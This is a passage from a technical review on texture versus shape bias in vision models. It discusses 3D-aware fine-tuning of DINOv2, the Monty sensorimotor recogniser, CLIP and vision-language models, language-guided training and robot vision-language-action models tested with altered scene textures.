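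$$L = 0.1\,L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{depth}} + L_{\text{keep}}$$

The first two terms penalise differences from the original photograph and from its depth map. The third penalises changes from DINOv2's original representations, to keep the network from losing what it has already learned. A fourth, very small term limits the density. ImageNet has no measured depths, so another model, ZoeDepth, estimated them from the photographs.

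After training, the researchers discarded the 3D parts, froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier on ImageNet labels. They compared it with one trained on the original DINOv2 encoder. The 3D training raised shape bias on the 2018 cue-conflict images, and raised it more in larger networks. The argument requires this kind of before-and-after comparison, but a higher shape bias does not by itself show that a network recognised more shapes.

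The team also measured accuracy on computer-generated objects with altered textures, on sketches and on ordinary photographs. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the 3D training.

| Version of DINOv2 | Altered textures, % | Sketches, % | Ordinary photographs, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.7 → 21.2 | 41.2 → 41.8 | 81.1 → 81.4 |
| Medium | 25.3 → 26.2 | 50.6 → 52.4 | 84.5 → 85.1 |
| Large | 34.5 → 36.4 | 59.3 → 59.5 | 86.3 → 86.5 |

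Every figure rose, so the network did not gain shape bias by getting worse at recognition overall. But accuracy on images with altered textures rose by at most 1.9 percentage points, and the network still misclassified nearly two thirds of those images. Moving from the medium network to the large one, without any 3D training, raised accuracy by 9.2 points.

Further experiments with the medium network suggest why the 3D training helped. When the researchers replaced the three grids with an ordinary decoder that still had to predict the image and its depth, accuracy on altered textures was 24.9%, slightly below the original 25.3%. The network apparently benefited only when it had to build an explicit 3D form, not when it just predicted depth. However, the two methods differed by only 1.3 points, and repeated training runs would make the difference more convincing.

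The 3D task also could not replace DINOv2's original training. A network trained from random weights on the 3D task alone scored 0.2% on altered textures and 14.4% on ordinary photographs. Without the term that preserved DINOv2's representations, accuracy on altered textures fell to 12.1%.

The network saw only single photographs, so this experiment did not test learning from self-motion. Its depth signal was also indirect, because ZoeDepth estimated it from the photographs. Painted illusions misled ZoeDepth and other models in later tests by Nguyen and colleagues, so its depth maps could have passed on errors caused by surface patterns, and measured depth might work better.

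Newer 3D training methods have mostly been tested on geometry. No more recent study seems to have measured shape bias before and after such training, although one may exist. *Improving 2D Feature Representations by 3D-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 improved depth estimates and the labelling of image regions. *Emergent Multi-View Geometry Through Self-Distillation* (September 2026) describes a network that learns from several views without 3D labels. More unlabelled data raised its accuracy at matching points between views from 87.5% to 94.9% on one set of indoor scenes. Depth labels may therefore be unnecessary for learning this kind of geometry, but accuracy at matching points does not measure object recognition.

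*DINOcular* (Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum, 2026) gave a network depth as an input and trained it to represent the same physical point similarly from different angles. The full version correctly matched 25.3% of points between views of objects 90 to 120 degrees apart, compared with 20.7% for a version with neither feature.

During development, combining detailed depth with linked views produced representations that were strong on spatial tasks but contained less visual information. The researchers corrected this by randomly withholding some depth detail during training. This points to a possible problem with grounding. If a depth sensor supplies the geometry, the network has less need to learn it from the image, so it may be no better at recognising shape when the sensor is absent. Geometry can also provide a shortcut. Almukhamedov and colleagues mention Sonata, a system for 3D point data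 whose designers suppressed some spatial information because the network could rely on the coordinates instead of learning useful features.

### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty uses its depth sensor both to learn objects and to recognise them. The sensor views a small patch of 64 by 64 pixels but passes on information about only the point at the centre. According to Leadholm and colleagues, this information includes the point's position and colour, the direction the surface faces, the directions in which it curves most and least, and the amount of curvature.

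While learning, Monty is told which object it is viewing and how the object is turned. It scans each one in 14 orientations and stores the points it senses in a 3D coordinate frame. Recognition begins without that help. Suppose the sensor lands on the side of a red mug. The patch is gently curved and red, which could describe many places on many objects. Monty therefore creates a large set of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, a place on it and a rotation. It calculates the rotation from the first observation:

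$$R_k = R_{\text{sensed}}\,R_{\text{stored}}^{-1}$$

Here $R_{\text{sensed}}$ is the patch's orientation in the world, and $R_{\text{stored}}$ is the orientation of the stored point it might match. The result is the rotation that would align the stored point with the sensed patch, so Monty can recognise an object in a new orientation.

The sensor then moves, and Monty calculates the displacement $v$ between the old point and the new one. It updates the supposed location $x_k$ for each hypothesis:

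$$x_k^{\text{new}} = x_k^{\text{old}} + R_k^{-1} v$$

If the sensor moves four centimetres sideways, its expected location on the object depends on the hypothesis being considered. It may be on the handle if the mug is upright, or near the rim if the mug is lying down. If the object is a soup can, the sensor would be somewhere on or near a smooth cylinder.

Monty compares the new observation with the points stored near each of these locations, and adjusts the evidence for the hypothesis:

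$$\Delta e_k = \Delta e_k^{\text{orientation}} + \Delta e_k^{\text{other}}, \qquad \Delta e_k^{\text{other}} \geq 0$$

The first part depends on whether the surface and its curves point in the expected directions, and it can be positive or negative. The second depends on colour and the amount of curvature, and it can only add evidence. If the sensor detects the tight curve of a handle, the curve's orientation may support the upright mug and count against the soup can. If the handle is blue instead of red, the mug gets no bonus for matching colour, but it isn't penalised.

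The process repeats until one hypothesis leads the others by a set margin or Monty reaches a limit, such as 500 steps. Monty can also choose where to look next by placing the models of its two leading candidates in the same coordinates and finding the point on the first that is farthest from the second. For a mug and a can, that point is likely to be on the mug's handle. In the simulation, the sensor jumps straight there.

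### Recognition with noise, new angles and one colour

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects:

| Condition | Objects named correctly, % | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations, no noise | 98.6 | 0° |
| Noise | 95.1 | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0 | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1 | 6° |
| Noise, new orientations and every surface the same blue | 73.1 | 7° |

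The noise included random location errors with a standard deviation of two millimetres and surface direction errors of about two degrees. Monty had not trained with noise or altered colours.

The last two rows are the most relevant. Turning every surface blue reduced accuracy by 15 percentage points, so Monty did use colour, but it could still identify almost three quarters of the objects from their geometry. Some of those objects are so similar in shape that people would struggle to tell them apart without colours or labels.

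In another analysis, the researchers looked at which objects gained evidence together. Cutlery, boxes and cups formed separate groups, and a yellow cup was far from a yellow box of sugar. This is evidence that Monty's representations emphasise shape over colour.

The blue condition is weaker evidence about texture. Each observation contains one colour from one point, so Monty cannot directly measure stripes, fur or grain within the patch. It can store a coarse pattern, such as the areas of a printed label, by recording different colours at different places. The blue condition removed that pattern too, but did not test the effect of a misleading one. In a conflict test, a sugar box might have a cracker box's colours in the corresponding places. The matching colours could then add evidence for the cracker box, while the mismatch would not reduce the evidence for the sugar box.

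The test also used the same 77 objects that Monty had learned, so it doesn't show whether Monty could identify a new mug with a different shape, as a classifier must do with an unfamiliar cat. To do that, Monty would need to have learned which differences in shape matter to the category.

The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, which received full images of the same objects, with depth information, on a black background. One transformer had already trained on 14 million photographs, and another started from scratch. To make the comparison fairer, Monty's sensor could turn but not travel around the object, and it could not choose points that would distinguish between the leading candidates.

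After one view of each object, Monty correctly identified about 50% of them in new orientations, compared with about 30% for the transformer trained from scratch and 1.3% for chance. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. The pretrained transformer learned to identify the objects about as efficiently as Monty, but was worse at estimating their rotation. When learning objects one at a time, Monty retained the earlier ones, but the transformer forgot them.

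These results favour Monty for learning from few examples, but they don't show which system relies less on texture, because the experiment included no noise or recolouring. Leadholm and colleagues left out noise because it would not have meant the same thing for both systems. Recolouring would have been easier to match, since both received colour and depth. Without these tests, there is no transformer result to compare with Monty's 73.1%, and Monty's advantage in the first few views can't be attributed to ignoring surface patterns.

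### What movement contributed

Leadholm and colleagues argue that movement is crucial to Monty's shape representations. A single patch is ambiguous, and Monty needs the distances between its observations to distinguish a mug from a loose collection of curved and flat pieces. This is a good reason to think that Monty could not recognise objects as it does without spatial displacements, but it doesn't show that movement made Monty favour shape over colour.

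Much of that preference was built in, since Monty receives depth and surface direction directly and a wrong colour never counts against a hypothesis. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) states the underlying principle that the relative positions of an object's features matter more than the features themselves.

An experiment with several sensors partly separates the effect of displacement from that of movement. The sensors view neighbouring patches at the same time. Monty keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each sensor and shares them between sensors after adjusting for the distances between the patches. For instance, if one sensor might be on the rim of a mug, another a few centimetres away should be on the handle. With more sensors, Monty needed far fewer movements to reach a decision, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The distances between observations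 seem to matter more than whether one sensor travelled between them. In principle, enough sensors could recognise an object without moving.

Better movements mainly made recognition faster. A version of Monty that follows surfaces like a finger scored 95.6% when it only followed prominent curves, and 96.4% when it could also jump to points that distinguished the leading candidates. The median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. Movement can also reveal a mug's hidden handle, which closer attention to the visible side cannot do. But that advantage comes from the additional views, which a set of cameras around the mug could also provide.

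To find out why Monty favours shape, researchers could change one part of it at a time. One version would let a mismatch in colour reduce the evidence as much as a mismatch in surface direction. Another would estimate depth from images. A third would receive all its observations at once, with their positions but without movement. Researchers would then test how well each version identified objects that carried the colours and patterns of other objects. If Monty still favoured shape when colour and surface direction had equal weight, but stopped doing so without movement, the claim that movement is responsible would have much stronger support.

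## Learning from images paired with language

Researchers pair images with language more often than with any other source of information. They have measured shape bias in many models trained this way, but in few or none trained with touch, movement or depth. Language is not sensory experience, since a caption doesn't let a model feel a mug or see its far side. But researchers can still use these models to test whether adding a second source of information reduces texture reliance at all.

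Models trained with language rely on shape much more than the ResNet-50 that classified a cat as an elephant. Most of them also learned from far more images, and more varied ones. Several experiments separate the effect of language from that of the training images, but very few of them used misleading textures.

### Training on captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which learned from 400 million internet images and their accompanying text. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the text. Training makes each image's list more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. The loss is essentially the one used for paired touch and images, with captions in place of touch recordings.

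CLIP can then name objects without further training. A program writes a sentence for each possible class, such as "a photo of a cat", and chooses the class whose sentence is most similar to the picture:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_c)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers for the picture, $g(t_c)$ is the list for the sentence about class $c$, and the cosine measures their similarity. If a picture of a cat with elephant skin has a similarity of 0.22 to the cat sentence and 0.25 to the elephant sentence, CLIP classifies it as an elephant.

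Captions could still discourage texture shortcuts, because the same word applies to objects with different surfaces. The word "mug" appears with striped mugs, plain mugs and drawings of mugs, and only what these have in common predicts the word. Neighbouring video frames, by contrast, show the same mug with the same pattern. Captions should help less with elephants, because nearly all elephants have the same skin texture. Ordinary labels also group different mugs together, so the benefit isn't specific to language.

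Captions are easier to collect than labels because they already accompany many images on the internet, while someone has to check that each ImageNet photograph has the right label. A captioned collection can therefore include plush and cartoon elephants, which have no wrinkled skin. If the reduction in texture reliance comes from those pictures, captions matter mainly because they make the pictures usable for training.

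Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, followed an open version of CLIP from random starting weights through 65 rounds of training. They checked whether the model matched each cue-conflict image more closely to the sentence for its shape or the sentence for its texture. Texture bias peaked early and then declined, while accuracy on ordinary pictures kept rising. They conclude that the model first learns surface features and later shifts towards more abstract, shape-based ones.

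The study didn't follow a model trained without captions, so the same change might occur in any network that trains for long enough on those images. The test also allowed only two answers, so the model could have chosen shape more often because it got better at recognising shapes or worse at recognising textures.

### Shape bias in vision-language models

A vision-language model adds a language model to a vision encoder, often CLIP's. The encoder divides the picture into patches and produces a list of numbers for each. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model then processes them along with the question and writes an answer. Designers often keep the encoder frozen while they train the other parts. (Some robot models have the same components but output movements.)

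*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* reports shape bias for a wide range of VLMs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers showed each model the 2018 cue-conflict images and asked which of sixteen lettered options best described each image. In a second test, the models wrote short descriptions of the images, and a separate text model matched each description to the closest class.

| Who or what answered | Date | Shape bias |
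|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 2015 design, tested in 2018 | 22% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, without a language model | 2021 | about 60% |
| VLMs, multiple choice | 2023 and 2024 | 53% to 74% |
| VLMs, short descriptions | 2023 and 2024 | mostly 54% to 73%, with lower outliers |
| People | tested in 2018 | 96% |

Most of the VLMs chose shape more often than texture, but none did so nearly as often as people. Among models that could do both tests, shape bias averaged 61.6% for multiple choice and 63.9% for descriptions.

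Although the models' shape bias was higher for descriptions, they seem to have named the shape slightly less often than in multiple-choice answers. Many descriptions were too general to match any class, and on average only 71.0% matched either the shape or the texture, compared with 78.9% of multiple-choice answers. Multiplying these figures by the shape bias gives a rough estimate that the models named the shape in 45% of descriptions and 49% of multiple-choice answers.

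GPT-4V, one of the best-known models in the study, gave an unusually large share of texture answers. It also refused to answer for 131 of the 1,280 images. Refusals don't count towards shape bias, so they can't directly explain its large share of texture answers.

All these models are now old. No shape-bias scores on these images seem to be available for VLMs released in 2026, although some may exist. The newest models may therefore score much higher or lower than the range in the table.

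### What the language model adds

The researchers also compared the shape bias of eleven VLMs with that of their own encoders. They had each encoder classify the images by itself, using the sentence method described above. The full VLM's shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below its encoder's, for Emu2-Chat, to 7.4 points above, for a version of InstructBLIP.

Five of the eleven models had a higher shape bias than their encoders and six had a lower one. The average difference was less than a tenth of a point. Only four differences were statistically significant, two increases and two decreases. So adding a language model did not generally increase shape bias. Most of the models' advantage over ResNet-50 was already present in their encoders.

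Even the largest increase is less impressive than it looks, because InstructBLIP also named either the shape or the texture 14.4 percentage points less often than its encoder did. Suppose the encoder named one of the two in 90% of images and had a shape bias of 60%. It would have named the shape in 54% of images and the texture in 36%. The VLM would then name the shape in about 51% and the texture in about 25%, so its shape bias would be higher even though it recognised slightly fewer shapes.

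The researchers instead emphasise that the language model changes individual decisions. They measured how often a VLM and its encoder made errors on the same images, after correcting for chance. The highest score was 78.7%, where 100% would be perfect agreement. They infer that the encoder provides information about both shape and texture, and that the language model mostly determines which of the two the VLM uses.

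The models' confidence in their answers fits this account. In the three VLMs the researchers examined, confidence in the shape answer was usually near 0% or near 100%, and so was confidence in the texture answer. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, shape and texture were the two most likely answers for only 17.7% of images, so when it called the altered cat a cat, "elephant" was usually not its second choice.

This is compatible with an average difference of nearly zero, because a language model can switch the classification of some images from texture to shape and of about as many others from shape to texture. As with slant, though, a better encoder may not change the model's answers.

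### Asking for shape or texture

A user can ask a VLM to attend to one cue, which isn't possible with an ordinary classifier. The same study tried instructions such as "Identify the primary shape in the image." It also used a language model to write new prompts, measure their effect and improve them. The shape bias of one model, InternVL-Chat 1.1, ranged from 49% to 72% depending on the prompt, with little change in how often its answers matched either cue.

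Prompts asking for texture generally had more effect than prompts asking for shape, which often gave results close to those of a neutral question. The best prompts may work less well on other images, because the search optimised them on the test images. Instructions also have a limited effect on people, since those told to ignore shape in the 2018 experiment still had a shape bias of about 70%.

In November 2026, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues repeated the idea in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* with newer models, including versions of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and InternVL3.5. They made pictures with seven kinds of conflict, such as one object in front of another, or a picture of one object with the name of another written over it, but did not test shape against texture. They searched for prompts using one set of classes and tested them on another, which is fairer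 than the earlier study's method.

The conflict most relevant to texture combined the coarse structure of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, but no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. Fine detail includes sharp outlines as well as fur and grain, so this isn't the same as a texture bias.

The table shows how often Qwen3.5-9B chose the cue the researchers wanted it to use, as a percentage of its answers that matched any cue in the picture.

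| Cue the researchers wanted | Neutral question | Optimised prompt | Learned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written word instead of the object | 12.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Object in front | 52.9 | 68.4 | 99.3 |
| Coarse structure | 55.8 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| Fine detail | 44.2 | 58.2 | 87.4 |

Prompts gave the researchers almost complete control over whether the model relied on the written word or the object beneath it, but much less over whether it relied on coarse or fine structure. To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to read the conflicting cues from each layer of the models. The classifiers could identify the words and objects almost perfectly, but reached at most 72% for coarse and fine structure. A prompt can't easily make the language model use information that the encoder hasn't passed on in a readable form.

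The learned tokens in the last column address this problem. They are 32 additional lists of numbers that enter the vision encoder together with the image patches, and training changes only these lists. The loss is

$$L = -\log p_t - \lambda \log \sum_{c \in S} p_c$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the class shown by the desired cue and $S$ contains all the classes shown in the picture. The first term rewards the desired answer. The second, whose strength is $\lambda$, discourages answers that match nothing in the picture. For a few cues, such as single colour channels, InternVL3.5-8B increasingly named objects that weren't there until the researchers gave the second term more weight.

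The tokens can therefore change how a model uses an image without touch or movement, and without retraining the rest of the model. But training them requires pictures in which the cues conflict, and someone has to decide which cue is right. The researchers could also train them to favour fine detail, so the method doesn't by itself make the model rely on shape.

Examples were much less effective than training. Adding five solved examples to the prompt hardly ever moved the models towards the desired cue, and Gavrikov and colleagues cite earlier work in which examples also failed to help VLMs recognise abstract shapes hidden in scenes. Larger Qwen3.5 models responded better to prompts, although the earlier study found no such advantage for larger InternVL models.

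Captions often repeat words that are visible in the picture, so learning from language can also teach a model a new shortcut, which is to name an object by the text printed on it. The smallest Qwen3.5 model named the object instead of the written word only 29.4% of the time, compared with 96.5% for a much larger version. A model that relies less on texture can therefore still misname an object because of text on its surface.

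### Captions or more varied pictures

CLIP has a shape bias of about 60%, but language may not be the cause, because CLIP was also trained on many more images than ResNet-50 and has a different design. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* cites earlier research in which CLIP training raised the shape bias of vision transformers but not of CNNs. This suggests that captions alone are not enough to raise shape bias.

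*Does language help generalization in vision models?* (Devillers, Choksi and colleagues, 2021) reports an early comparison of networks that all used ResNet-50 designs. Four had learned from images or video together with text, and the others from images alone. The researchers tested how well each network's features could separate new categories of digits, clothes, birds and other objects, sometimes from one example per category. On average, the networks trained with language did worse.

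The best network overall was trained on 14 million labelled images, far fewer than CLIP's 400 million, so combining language with a huge image collection did not guarantee better features. But the networks trained with language were trained on different images from those trained without it, so the result is weak evidence about the separate effect of captions. It is also weak evidence about texture reliance, because Devillers and colleagues did not test misleading textures.

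Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the causes more carefully. They wanted to explain why CLIP lost less accuracy than other models on unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches, artworks and objects at odd angles. A model that is more accurate on ImageNet usually does better on these pictures too, so they measured effective robustness:

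$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big)$$

The function $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the new pictures expected of an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. For example, ImageNet-trained models typically lose 12 points on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, while CLIP models lose about 6. If a CLIP model scores 75% on the original test, its expected score on the new test is 63% and its actual score is about 69%, so its effective robustness is about 6 points.

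The team then recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained some networks on these captions and others on the usual labels for the same photographs. The caption-trained networks were no more robust than expected from their ImageNet accuracy.

In another experiment, Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million captioned images from Flickr, at first without the captions. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as ordinary labels. This simple method was about as accurate as CLIP training on the same collection. They conclude that the variety of the training images accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. Language helps indirectly, by letting researchers use varied images without labelling each one.

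This is good evidence against a large benefit from captions, but the first experiment was unlikely to reveal one. For 94% of the photographs, the captions included the class name, so they contained much the same information as the labels. The best caption-trained network classified only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Captions might contribute more in a stronger model or when they describe what labels leave out. Sketches and artworks are also a weaker test of texture reliance than cue-conflict images.

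More recent studies compare training with captions to training without text. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained two vision transformers of the same design on the same 10 million images, one with CLIP's method and the other with DINO, which learns by matching different views of the same picture. The two models were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO) and on the newly collected version (53.0% and 53.5%). CLIP was much better at distinguishing car models (74.7% against 54.1%) and bird species (52.3% against 43.0%).

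Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of pictures that one network represented as similar and the other as different. CLIP tended to group pictures of the same kind of object or with the same written words, while DINO responded more to colour and visual style. This hints that captions might reduce reliance on surface appearance. However, the average similarity between different simple patterns, such as grids and dots, was 0.478 for DINO and 0.497 for CLIP. The difference is small, and the two networks' scores may not be on the same scale.

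Neither network was tested on cue-conflict images. Because the two networks have the same design and training images, testing them on the 2018 cue-conflict images would be an unusually well-controlled test of whether captions reduce texture bias.

Training without captions has also worked at much larger scales. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) compares CLIP with image-only training on the same web images, using networks with up to 7 billion parameters. The image-only networks improved more as they grew, and they matched CLIP on a wide range of questions about pictures. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) reports that, among image-only methods, learning to fill in hidden parts of a picture puts more emphasis on local features and texture, while training like DINO's organises pictures more by category. The choice of visual task may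 therefore matter as much as the presence of captions.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* compares three caption-trained OpenCLIP models with three DINOv2 models, which learned from images alone. It reports that all six preferred shape on the REFINED-BIAS images, which show each cue separately. On the original conflict images, the OpenCLIP models had no clear preference for shape. The DINOv2 results show that a model can develop a preference for shape on the REFINED-BIAS images without captions, but the comparison doesn't measure the effect of captions because the two groups trained on different images. DINOv2 was also among the best networks on the visual anagrams, although the best caption-trained models scored higher.

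### Adding words to the same images

Schaumlöffel, Aubret and colleagues (2023), in *Caregiver Talk Shapes Toddler Vision*, tested whether a caregiver's speech could help a child learn to recognise objects. They simulated a toddler turning 3,574 toys in a furnished home, with other toys scattered on the floor. A network learned by linking the toddler's views from the same play session. When there was speech, it also learned to match each view to its accompanying sentence. The sentences came from transcripts of real caregivers, with the names of the toys filled in.

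Real caregivers don't always name the toy a child is holding, so the researchers added speech to only a tenth of the pictures, and half of those sentences named a toy in the background instead. In a 20-second play session, the toddler heard the name of the toy it was holding about once. Even so, the network recognised the categories of new toys better than it did without speech, though not as well as with a caregiver who always named the right toy.

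Doubling or halving how often the caregiver named the toy had a large effect, because the network had to work out which word in each sentence was the name. When speech was extremely rare, the network became slightly worse at recognising individual toys than it was in silence.

In this simulation, the benefit must come from the words, since the toys and the play were the same with and without speech. This result fits the theory that children learn to attend to shape as they learn nouns. But the researchers did not test toys with misleading surfaces, so better category recognition is not evidence that the network used texture less.

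The most direct evidence that language reduces texture reliance comes from Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, published in October 2026. They trained networks on ordinary labelled images, with or without help from a language model whose weights stayed frozen. In their explicit method, the language model converts a description of each class into a list of numbers. The vision network then learns to make its pictures as similar to one another as the descriptions of their classes are:

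$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \frac{\lambda}{N^2} \sum_{i,j} \left(s^{\text{vision}}_{ij} - s^{\text{language}}_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures in a batch. One value of $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between pictures $i$ and $j$, and the other is the similarity between the descriptions of their classes. If the descriptions of cats and dogs have a similarity of 0.8 but the network gives a cat picture and a dog picture a similarity of 0.5, that pair adds 0.09 to the sum. Texture could help reduce this error, because cats and dogs both have fur and trucks do not.

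In the implicit method, the network's visual features pass through part of a language model before reaching the classifier. The method uses no text, so the language model contributes only what its weights already encode.

Both kinds of guided network lost less accuracy than the unguided one as texture alterations in the test photographs became stronger, and both relied more on shape in images whose shape and texture conflicted. All the networks had the same training images, so a more varied image collection cannot explain the difference.

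But the guidance could help in ways unrelated to meaning, such as by adding a constraint that discourages simple solutions. To check this, Gowda and colleagues repeated the explicit method with descriptions assigned to the wrong classes and with a language model with random weights. They ran these tests on small photographs of ten kinds of object, on photographs of faces in which hair colour was misleading, and on a task in which the network learned from one style of picture after another.

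| Accuracy, % | Objects | Faces | Changing picture styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language guidance | 94.8 | 61.3 | 24.2 |
| Random language model | 91.1 | 67.3 | 22.3 |
| Descriptions of the wrong classes | 93.1 | 68.9 | 24.8 |
| Class names only | 95.0 | 70.0 | 26.3 |
| Correct descriptions | 95.1 | 72.1 | 27.7 |

The researchers conclude that the meaning of the descriptions drives the gains. The results for objects and changing styles support this, because the wrong descriptions helped little or did harm. On the faces, however, the wrong descriptions produced about 70% of the improvement. That task had only two classes, male and female, so if the researchers swapped the two descriptions, the similarity between them would be unchanged and the network would receive the same guidance as before.

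The random language model is a better control for the faces, and it still produced more than half of the improvement. The implicit method gave a similar result, raising accuracy on the faces from 61.3% to 75.9%, while a version with shuffled language-model weights reached 70.9%. Much of the resistance to misleading hair colour therefore seems to come from something other than knowledge of language. The researchers did not repeat these controls on the conflict images, so the shift from texture to shape might have the same explanation.

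## How robots trained to act cope with changed surfaces

If acting on objects taught models to ignore surface patterns, robot models should keep working when only the surfaces around them change, but only some do. In simulated tests from 2025, the steadiest models lost less than 5 percentage points when the walls or table had a new texture, while others lost more than 50.

The successes are hard to credit to acting, though, because most robot models learn by copying recordings, and many start with vision encoders already trained on internet images.

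### Learning from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *REKI* (Marrie, Pacaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent design. A vision-language model turns the images and instruction into lists of numbers, and a smaller network, the action expert, uses them to produce the next short stretch of movement.

Most of the training data were demonstrations, many recorded while a person steered a robot by remote control. Marrie and colleagues added about 350,000 recordings of people handling objects, filmed with head-mounted or hand-held cameras. A tenth of the training samples were images paired with text, which help the model keep the visual knowledge it started with. Marrie and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on demonstrations of the tasks in each test.

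The action expert learns to recover a recorded movement $A$ from a mixture of that movement and random noise $\epsilon$:

$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)A + \tau\epsilon, \qquad L = \left\| v(A^{\tau}, \tau, c) - (\epsilon - A) \right\|^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the share of noise, $c$ is the images, the instruction and the robot's current position, and $v$ is the network's output. Suppose the person moved the gripper 4 centimetres to the right and the noise is −2. An equal mixture of the two is 1, and the correct output is −2 − 4 = −6. When the robot is working, it starts from noise alone and subtracts the network's output over ten steps. With a perfect network, it would go from −2 to −2 − (−6) = 4, the movement the person made.

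The loss depends only on how closely the model matches the recording. The model doesn't drop a mug during this training, so it can't learn from misjudging the handle. A body gathered the data, but a person chose its movements, so the model is in much the same position as the kitten in Held and Hein's experiment that rode in a basket.

If every demonstration takes place on the same striped table, a model can learn to position the gripper using the stripes around a mug, which fill much more of the image than the mug does. It can then reproduce the recordings perfectly but fail when someone lays a tablecloth. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* that fine-tuning on a narrow set of scenes encourages reliance on the background. It can also teach a model to grasp whatever is in front of it. When they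 put one grocery item on a table and asked for a different one, three well-known VLAs picked up the wrong item, often in more than 75% of attempts.

Models can also tie a movement to an object's appearance. In Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues' *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. Two existing vision-language-action models performed both tasks almost perfectly but couldn't reliably rotate the banana. Carrots and bananas differ in shape as well as surface, so this isn't specifically a texture shortcut, but it arises in the same way, because the object's appearance was enough to predict the movement in every demonstration.

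### New walls and tables in simulation

The leading models now score almost the same on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports success rates between 96.5% and 98.1% for all six models it compares.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the tasks harder in *LIBERO-Plus* by changing one of seven things at a time: background texture, camera position, the robot's starting pose, lighting, the wording of the instruction, image noise or the layout of objects. For texture, they gave the walls a new surface from a collection of 950, for example brick instead of paint, or changed the surface of the table or floor. The table below shows the success rates of eight of the ten models and variants they tested.

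| Success, % | Unaltered | New textures | New camera position | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 58.3 | 36.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 80.0 | 4.3 | 50.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 24.8 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 50.5 | 4.0 | 41.1 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 0.3 | 30.2 |

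Across all ten, success fell by an average of 23 points with new textures, 62 with a new camera position and 60 with a new starting pose. The smaller drop with new textures looks encouraging, but the two larger drops fit poorly with the argument from action. A model that had learned the geometry of its task should cope with a different viewpoint or a slightly different arm position.

Other tests by Fei and colleagues suggest why new textures did less harm. Extra objects in the scene had little effect on several models, but success dropped sharply when the target object was in a new place. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. Fei and colleagues conclude that some models had largely memorised the movements.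 A model that repeats a memorised movement doesn't need much information from the walls or table, so a high score with new textures is weak evidence that it recognises objects by shape.

The models relied on their cameras, since success fell to nearly zero when every image was black. With only the outside camera blacked out, three models that also had a camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. Fei and colleagues attribute the models' resistance to lighting changes to this close-up view. The wrist camera doesn't seem to explain their resistance to new textures, because a version of OpenVLA-OFT without it scored 92.5% on them, almost exactly the same as the version with it.

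More varied demonstrations helped, though mostly with changes other than texture. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. On the final benchmark of 10,030 tasks, its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera positions, from 91.0% to 93.9% with new textures, and only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

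Newer models have improved on these results overall, but not consistently on texture. REKI, from October 2026, ranks first on LIBERO-Plus among VLAs pretrained on public data. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested a method called JAM with two base models on 1,506 of the tasks. Each version improved on its baseline in six of the seven categories, but one version did not improve in the background category.

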